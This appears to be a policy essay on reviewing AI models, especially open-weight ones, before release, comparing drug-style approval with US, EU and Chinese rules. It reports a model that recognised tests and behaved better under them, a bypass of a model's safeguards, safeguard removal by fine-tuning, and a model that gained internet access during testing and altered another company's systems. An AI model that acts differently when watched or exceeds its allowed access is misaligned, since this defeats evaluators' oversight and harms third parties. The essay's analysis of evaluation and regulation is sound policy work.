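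DeepSeek had published R1-0528 four months earlier. The results could help a business avoid the model or put its own safeguards around it, but no one could take back weights that people had already downloaded. The results are also of little use for judging the risk from expert attackers, who could remove the safeguards from any of the open-weight models. The Commerce Department wants American AI companies to succeed, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese ones. However, other researchers can download the same weights and check the department's work.

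The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published tests of five publicly available models in May 2024. Basic tricks defeated the safeguards of all five, and some models gave harmful answers even when testers used no tricks. The institute did not name the models, so users could not tell which to avoid. A warning after release is more useful for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because the closed model's developer can still fix the fault.

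Evaluating an open-weight model is most valuable before its weights are released, when outsiders still depend on the developer for access. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss at that stage, but METR's own summary became public only in October 2025, more than two months after the release. Tests after release can still influence later decisions, because a developer or regulator needs to know how dangerous existing models are before judging the marginal risk of the next one.

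### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. In the Volkswagen scandal, engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, so that cars ran cleanly during the tests but polluted heavily on the road. An AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

After Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests unusually often, Meta searched the model's written reasoning for comments such as "this is a classic ethical dilemma prompt testing AI alignment". Muse Spark made such comments in 17.6 percent of cases on average on public tests, compared with 1.0 percent on Meta's unpublished tests. The model's training data may have included material about the public tests, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic.

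Recognising a test sometimes coincided with better behaviour. In one test, which asked questions about missing images, Muse Spark invented an answer in 14 percent of cases when it mentioned a possible test and in 32 percent when it didn't. It mentioned a test in only 7 percent of cases, so these lowered the overall failure rate by about one percentage point. If it had recognised the test every time, and if recognition caused the difference, the measured failure rate would have been less than half the real one. Meta cautions that something else might explain the difference. For instance, the questions that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest.

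Muse Spark almost never mentioned being tested during Meta's tests of dangerous capabilities. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators with deeper access can look for signs of recognition inside the model or study records of what it did during ordinary work. Apollo plans to use such records at OpenAI.

Evaluators can also keep their tests secret, which Meta's figures suggest would help. This is difficult with a closed model, because the questions usually pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could record them and train on them. If the weights are published, evaluators can run the model on their own machines instead.

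## Whether drug-style approval would work for AI models

Outside evaluators can't stop the release of an AI model, so some people want an agency that could. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2016, because he thought opaque software resembled complex drugs. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to senators an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects these and other early proposals.

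### From analogy to procedure

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, 2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared models such as GPT-4 with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It proposed that developers prove a general-purpose model safe before selling it, because its faults can spread into every product built on it. Some high-risk uses would need further approval. Because there was no agreement on what a model must demonstrate to count as safe, the regulator would start with light approval requirements and strong disclosure rules, then set stricter standards as it learned more.

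The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, neither endorsed nor rejected a new agency. It thought the FDA's methods suited finished applications better than the models they are built on. A regulator can test whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, for example, but can't list everything that might go wrong with a model that also writes contracts and computer code. The institute also complained that AI policy focused on harm and rarely asked companies to prove that their products worked.

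Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed approval procedure, based mainly on how the US government certifies aircraft designs. A company would need permission to train any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. It would describe the model, forecast its abilities and show that it would be hard to steal. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to test whether the model met each one. The company would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a "deployment card" stating how the company could offer it and what precautions the company must maintain.

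More recent proposals cover law and timing in more detail. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring approval for training a model, publishing its weights and offering online access to it. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency these powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests moving towards an approval requirement in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a case that each run was acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval.

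The White House briefly considered drug-style approval in May 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process for releasing such models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Technology companies and other White House officials objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order President Trump signed in June expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

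### Carpenter and Ezell's six conditions

Approval works for drugs partly because drugs are easy to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that help the FDA, and the table shows how they apply to AI models.

| Condition | Drugs | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | One molecule | Mostly, because the company controls each version | Only until other people alter the weights |
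| Identifiable firms | One sponsor | Yes | The developer, but not everyone who alters or runs the model |
| Measurable risks | Mostly known side effects | Poorly | Worse, because testers must also foresee alterations |
| Observable testing | Trials are hard to hide | Only if the company must open its records | The same before publication; afterwards anyone can test in private |
| Observable development | Secret sales are difficult | Large training runs, but not all internal use | The original training, but not later changes |
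| Supporting industry | Doctors, pharmacists and insurers | A few large firms with compliance staff | Hosting sites and cloud companies |

A drug's molecule stays the same, so reports from thousands of patients all concern one product. AI models change quickly, and connecting one to new tools can make it more capable without changing its weights. But while a model remains on its developer's servers, a regulator could require the developer to number each version and report important changes.

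The companies that train leading models are also easy to find. After publication, however, a two-person start-up with few resources for testing could adapt Muse Spark Open to give medical advice without knowing much about how Meta trained it. Someone else could post an altered copy under a false name, and the regulator might never find them.

The risks of any advanced model are hard to measure. Doctors know how to detect liver damage from a drug and what usually follows, so a trial mainly has to show how often it happens. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the catastrophes an AI model could cause. Carpenter and Ezell warn that tests tend to cover dangers people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

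*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one group should write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurers should estimate their likelihood and cost. Repeating the exercise would gradually identify events that no one had imagined before. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of disasters per year multiplied by the average damage from each.

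The US Treasury already runs part of this exercise for terrorism. In 2026 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if terrorists blew up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attacked a cloud provider at about the same time. Another of the programme's scenarios, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar programme for AI and notes that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

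These exercises are better at estimating damage than probability. A $240 billion disaster costs an average of $240 million a year if it happens once in 1,000 years, and $2.4 billion a year if it happens once in 100. A regulator would also need to know how much a particular model changed those odds, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes on which to base that estimate.

A drug trial needs the FDA's permission, hospitals and patients, whereas an AI developer can run a test overnight and report only the result it likes. The law could make this testing visible by requiring developers to record every run and let inspectors read the records. That would take many skilled inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The FDA has trouble getting companies to finish tests once a drug is on sale. Companies had completed only 26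 of 85 required follow-up studies within five years of the FDA's 2008 approvals.

Training a frontier model from scratch requires a large data centre, so a cloud company could report it to the regulator. But a company might use an unapproved model internally, and more efficient training could make secret projects easier. Altering published weights takes far less computing power than training the original, so a regulator would be unlikely to notice, especially if the work took place abroad.

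Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they will need its approval for their next product. An AI regulator would have similar influence over OpenAI or Meta, because they release models frequently, but not over an anonymous person who altered one model and disappeared. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for effective approval exist yet. They see enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacles, though they think governments could learn to overcome them.

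### One approval, thousands of versions

Suppose a regulator approves a model's weights and users publish 2,000 altered versions within a month. Most are harmless, such as one with improved Welsh, but a few give instructions for making explosives when asked. If each version took two working days to check, one reviewer would need about 18 years to finish.

The regulator would have to decide which changes to a model create a new product. The amount of extra training is a poor guide, because training on a few harmful examples can remove a model's safeguards, while training on far more Welsh text may not make it any more dangerous.

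One solution is to approve the worst-case version. If a model was still acceptably safe after worst-case testing like OpenAI's, the approval could cover all 2,000 versions.

The regulator might specify a test that gives ten experts $1 million and three months to attack the model, but it would need a safety margin because later attackers may have better methods. It would also have to refuse some models that are safe as released but dangerous when altered. Refusing them would be a loss, but approving only the safe version makes little sense when publishing it gives people the means to create the dangerous one.

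Developers could also describe planned and foreseeable modifications in advance, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends. The regulator could then clear routine changes, such as adding a language, without a new review. This would help honest businesses, but someone planning an attack would not submit a description.

The Ada Lovelace Institute would also require hosting sites and cloud companies to act against models that have caused, or are likely to cause, serious harm. Hugging Face could remove a version that explains how to make explosives, and a cloud company could stop running it, but neither could reach private copies. Hosts would also need a way to find the few dangerous versions among thousands.

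Regulators could instead review each important use of an altered model. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Under one proposal, the developer of the underlying model could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a capsule manufacturer giving the FDA a formula it doesn't want to share with the drug company using the capsule. Reviewing each use could keep a badly altered model out of a hospital, but it would not stop a criminal from using one at home.

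Worst-case approval is the only one of these remedies that deals with malicious alterations before anyone can download the weights. Reviewing individual uses works better for ordinary failures, such as wrong medical advice, because those depend on the model's version and how people use it.

### Arguments against licensing

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to Hassett's remark, argues that requiring approval for AI models would repeat the FDA's harmful delays on a larger scale. Delaying a heart drug hurts people with heart disease, but delaying a general-purpose model could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and much of the economy at once. The essay says drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models stay in use for 10 to 15 months.

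Comparing AI review to the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug exaggerates the likely delay, because discovery and human trials take up most of that time. People can also keep using the previous AI model while they wait. Suppose a new model would be worth $12 billion a year more than the old one. A two-month review would cost $2 billion. If the model might cause $100 billion of harm, the review would be worth its cost only if it cut the chance of that harm by more than 2 percentage points. Few models are likely to be that dangerous, so the cost of delay is a good reason not to review every release.

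The essay also warns that large companies can afford lawyers and long delays, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't. The AI Now Institute, which favors regulation much more, agrees that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition among drug companies. Salvador would require approval only for models trained with a large amount of computing power, which would exempt most small developers. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, and lowering the threshold to cover more of the dangerous models would also cover more small developers.

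Open-weight developers could suffer most, because they would have to pass a harder test to give away a product that may earn them little. If they stopped releasing models, users would depend more heavily on a few companies with closed models. Public funding for worst-case testing could reduce this problem.

An approval agency would also give the government power over companies it dislikes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects officials to use that power for political punishment, and thinks the danger is greater for products that help people express themselves. Recent political pressure on the FDA makes this concern hard to dismiss. Congress could make abuse harder, though not impossible, by limiting the regulator to specific dangers, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and by requiring deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

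*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also suggests that requiring approval could be an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a government restriction on speech before publication. Mark and Scher reply that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, because weights are machine instructions that people can't read as a statement of ideas, though they expect it to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. They think courts could uphold a licensing system with proper procedures even if weights were treated as speech. They acknowledge that the law on software and speech is unsettled.

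Regulators also lack expertise, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. The law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised the AI Now Institute, has argued that much of our knowledge of how drugs work exists because companies needed evidence for the FDA. An AI regulator might likewise lead companies to produce the knowledge it needs. But Carpenter and Ezell note that drug approval took most of a century to develop, and a catastrophic AI mistake could happen much sooner.

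Governments can start building expertise before they require approval. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend this while avoiding overregulation in the short term. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, suggests that the UK AI Security Institute should advise an independent regulator but not become one, so that companies remain willing to work with it. Mark and Scher consider approval a sound policy but admit that the procedures American agencies must follow may be too slow for AI, a problem that more experts would not solve.

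A national regulator also can't stop foreign developers from publishing model weights. If the United States had refused approval for Kimi K3, Moonshot could still have released it in China. Carpenter and Ezell point out that strict American drug rules did not lead to a race to the bottom, and that Europe moved towards American standards instead. But a foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell to Americans, whereas a developer that gives its model away has less to lose from an American ban.

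### Which parts could work separately

Governments could take a middle course, requiring testing without giving a regulator the power to refuse a release. Few developers now seem to run worst-case tests on the most capable open-weight models, and such a rule could require them. But a company could still release a model that failed. The AI Now Institute observes that large technology firms often treat fines as an ordinary cost, while the FDA can keep a product off the market.

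Access to raw results would make required tests harder to manipulate. A regulator could read the transcripts, look for abandoned runs and ask independent experts to repeat the analysis. It could start before anyone agreed on how much risk was acceptable. The regulator would need secure facilities and skilled staff, but the developer would already have most of the data.

A power to delay releases would give those staff time to act on what they found, and would be most useful before a company publishes a model's weights. For example, a regulator might have 30 days to examine a model and could extend the review once if it gave written reasons. If the regulator did nothing, the company could release the model, as drug companies could under the 1938 Act. This default would limit the harm from a slow or politically motivated agency, but it would let a dangerous model through if the agency ran out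 of time.

Incident reporting requires less advance agreement about what is dangerous. According to the accounting firm EY, a proposed federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would combine incident reporting with mandatory outside audits and whistleblower protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have reports cover near misses as well as actual harm. A company could use reports to fix a hosted model within days. With open-weight models, the version involved may be unknown, and reports would mainly help regulators judge later releases.

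A veto is the hardest power to use well, because the regulator must decide when a model is too dangerous to release at all. For closed models, the power to delay release and order corrections could do much of what a veto does. But a regulator can't recall weights once they are public, so the case for a veto is strongest with open-weight models, even though approval fits them worst in other ways. Congress could limit the veto to models whose worst-case versions would give serious help with mass killing or attacks on vital infrastructure, and let developers publish the rest after testing.

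## External review of open-weight releases: current rules and proposals

The United States, the European Union and China all review some AI models, but none of them requires a developer to get approval before publishing a model's weights. The American government reportedly tests only closed models. European regulators mostly act after release, and China's rules mainly cover the output of public AI services.

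### The American testing framework

The American system began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

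The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. The oversight is also narrow and would not cover a model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the White House's AI framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with AI companies on August 4. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,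 while Meta might not have to take part.

The White House's voluntary plan for vetting AI models exempts open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Reports differ on whether the exemption includes Chinese models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for American companies, while some critics think it covers everyone. The difference matters little for now, because a voluntary American program can't compel a Chinese company to submit anything.

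The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model, so reviewing those safeguards would be of little use, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with China's. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) adds that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

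The first reason supports testing open-weight models without their safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, rather than leaving them untested. The second is a real benefit, but a reviewer could weigh it for each model. A blanket exemption makes sense only if the benefit outweighs the risk however capable the model is.

American policy under President Biden was divided on this question. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised that the government should decide which powerful models need testing before their developers publish the weights, and should make the results public where possible. But the export rule the administration issued in January 2025 covered some closed weights and no published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

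The exemption means that the government examines models that a developer could still correct or switch off, and ignores those that nobody can recall.

The secrecy also favors large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it for selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, so a small company can't tell whether its next model would be covered, or whether it would still be exempt if its plans changed. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on September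 10, and it remained unpublished in October.

The test questions may need to stay secret, but the government could still publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can challenge it.

### How the government withdrew two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this was an "is informed" requirement, which the department can impose on a company by notifying it.

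The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to two models gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

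Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the technique to find a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Officials may have had stronger evidence than Anthropic saw, but outsiders had no way to check.

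According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. The legal basis was uncertain because the law is unclear on whether using a hosted model from abroad counts as an export when the weights stay on American servers and only the answers cross the border. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

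The order worked quickly because both models were closed, and it could not have undone a release of their weights.

### From a voluntary program to de facto licensing

On June 26, OpenAI also limited a release, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, as Conner had argued in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Together, the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it, though no single step created a licensing system. A company can legally refuse to take part, but after June it has to consider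 that the government might respond with an export order. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky.

Critics on the right reached the same conclusion as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary program was really an involuntary approval system.

This system gives companies less protection than drug approval does. The FDA lists the deficiencies when it rejects an application, but Anthropic lost access to its market without learning exactly what it had to disprove.

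### Independence from companies and from politics

The government had authority over Anthropic in June and no share in the company's profits. In that respect it was much more independent than a developer judging its own model, but it is harder to argue that it was independent of politics.

The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. While the government was reviewing the company's products, it was also trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and nobody has shown that the dispute caused it. But without published criteria or detailed reasons, people outside the government can't easily tell a security decision from a reprisal.

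Other critics see a wider pattern. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. That hasn't happened, but the framework's secrecy would make it hard to detect.

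The exemption for open-weight models raises a related problem. The administration has a stake in the release of American open models because it wants them to beat Chinese ones. Like the NIH with pathogen research, it both promotes a technology and decides how closely to check it.

A law could reduce these conflicts without removing the government's power to act quickly. Conner would let the president temporarily restrict a model, but would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

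### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The Act spares developers of openly licensed models some paperwork, unless the models pose such a risk. The developer of a large open-weight model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, much as the developer of a closed one must.

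The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users, because a developer can't watch what people do with private copies.

Companies that sign the code promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

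The first exception avoids repeating tests on nearly identical models, but the company itself compares the models. The second could matter a great deal because few organisations can do this work. Under the code, a shortage of evaluators can allow a release without any outside evaluation, whereas it would delay a drug-style approval.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €300 million for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, almost a third of annual turnover, for a start-up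 with a turnover of €50 million.

These powers are considerable, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw weights months after publication, the order couldn't remove private copies. The threat of a fine is therefore useful mainly before publication, when it can persuade the developer to test the model properly.

### China

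China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to public services based on either open or closed models. Before offering a service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on the dangers of advanced AI. A technical standard issued in 2024, for example, calls for a service to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions.

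Refusal tests are of limited use for open-weight models, because users can retrain the models to answer. China's measures exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory that only posts weights on a foreign website may not need an assessment.

Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on Chinese companies' most advanced models. Such controls could stop a dangerous release, but officials might equally use them to keep a safe and valuable model in the country.

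### Proposals for reviewing open weights

The simplest proposal is to review open and closed models on the same terms. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing weights is a business choice that shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing risks. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy says it would be odd if that plan exempted the newer model from the same scrutiny.

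MacCarthy would ban models that fail review. He answers the objection that users can strip out the safeguards by arguing that people can do this to closed models too, either through further training or by using their answers to train another model. This argument is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can refuse harmful training jobs and block accounts. Reviewing the released version would still protect most people from accidents, since they never remove a model's safeguards. Guarding against deliberate misuse would also require worst-case testing.

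Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose that openness depend on demonstrated safety. Government safety institutes would develop thresholds and testing methods. Developers could publish most models freely but would give the riskier ones only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank does with health data. Other researchers could use a model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some models might never be safe enough to publish.

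One argument for common standards starts with two releases from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. These benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a model could help make a weapon, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous, but no common test existed that could have shown whether it was.

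Approved access also carries a risk of leaks. If 1,000 researchers receive the weights and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent. Controlled environments are therefore much safer for the most dangerous models. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines also plans to release models in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. But it would judge the evidence itself, whereas Özcan and colleagues want outside standards.

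The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* focuses more on the risk that American companies publish too few open-weight models. Leading laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese companies that copy their models. The institute would have Congress grant this "safe harbor" to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

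This would give closed developers a reason to accept outside review, and customers could base their plans on American models instead of Chinese ones. But a schedule would pressure the evaluators, as deadlines seem to have done at the FDA. A company that already publishes weights and doesn't want the antitrust exemption could also ignore the evaluation.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they apply at the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence for each download would be a poor choice because, as an article in Just Security points out, developers would have to check every customer, which would destroy open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that open weights have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can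 practically contain them after publication. Controls would have more effect if they applied before publication or to the companies that supply computing power.

### Bills in Congress

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it much harder for the government to refuse a release. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

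A court process would protect companies from orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But unlike drug law, the draft puts the burden of proof on the government rather than the developer, which would be especially risky for open weights. Before publication, the government might strongly suspect that a catastrophe was imminent but have little proof, and by the time it had proof, people would have copied the model.

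In a critique of another plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The plan's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, and the 1938 drug law had a similar problem. The institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

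Lawmakers have also introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner calls early attempts to address some of the problems with the current system.

| Proposal | Who reviews | Who bears the burden of proof | Who can refuse | Foreign releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same review for open and closed models | A government program | The developer | The government, by banning models that fail | Must meet the same standards to enter the American market |
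| Tiered release | Developers and evaluators, using safety institutes' thresholds | The developer | The developer, unless a government makes the thresholds binding | Safety institutes would agree on common standards |
| Antitrust safe harbor | Independent evaluators | The developer | The evaluators, but only for companies that join | No ban; American models would compete with them |
| Export controls at chokepoints | The Commerce Department | The company that needs a licence | The Commerce Department | Affected only where they depend on companies or goods under American control |
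| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators | The government | A court | A court order would bind only those within its reach |

The stricter proposals could face constitutional challenges. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

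### Weights published abroad

The most common objection to national review is that it would burden domestic developers without stopping anyone else. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

How far this is true depends on the marginal risk of the model under review. If an American model is six months ahead of anything people can download, blocking its release could keep its most dangerous abilities out of circulation for about that long. Software companies could use the time to repair flaws. National review is therefore most useful for models that would be more capable than any existing open-weight model.

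MacCarthy first replies that a ban could reach the companies that distribute and run models. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run large models on rented computers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. If American hosting sites and cloud companies refused to handle a banned model, most businesses and casual users would give it up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, also recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

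MacCarthy compares hosting controls to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. But the comparison is weaker for catastrophic misuse. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and hosting controls stop 900 of them. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the skill to cause a disaster, and 15 of those 20 can find a copy and rent computers abroad, the controls reduce the number of serious threats by only a quarter.

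The second reply is that foreign developers want American customers. MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to pass the same safety review before entering the American market. The threat of losing that market has some force even against a company that gives its model away. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its models has tripled since it released Kimi K3, and that the model's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot could lose some of that money if American companies stopped using K3. The threat would not deter an anonymous group or a company with no business in the United States.

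The administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful. The restrictions Congress has passed apply to the government's own purchases and systems, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

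MacCarthy's third reply is that the United States should negotiate with China. The two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centers, and he thinks they could do the same on narrow technical risks such as biological weapons. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Axios. MacCarthy argues that exempting open models from American review gives up leverage, because China would have more reason to cooperate if its companies needed to pass that review.

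An agreement on open weights would be harder to reach than one on crime. Sharma argues that China gives models away to draw other countries into using its cloud services, chips and training programs, so limits on publication could reduce its influence. But a pandemic started with the help of a Chinese model could kill people in China too, and the Chinese government is already considering controls on its best weights. The two governments could begin by agreeing to test whether models help people make biological weapons before their companies publish the weights. Each could then check the other's compliance by downloading the models and repeating the tests, though only after publication.
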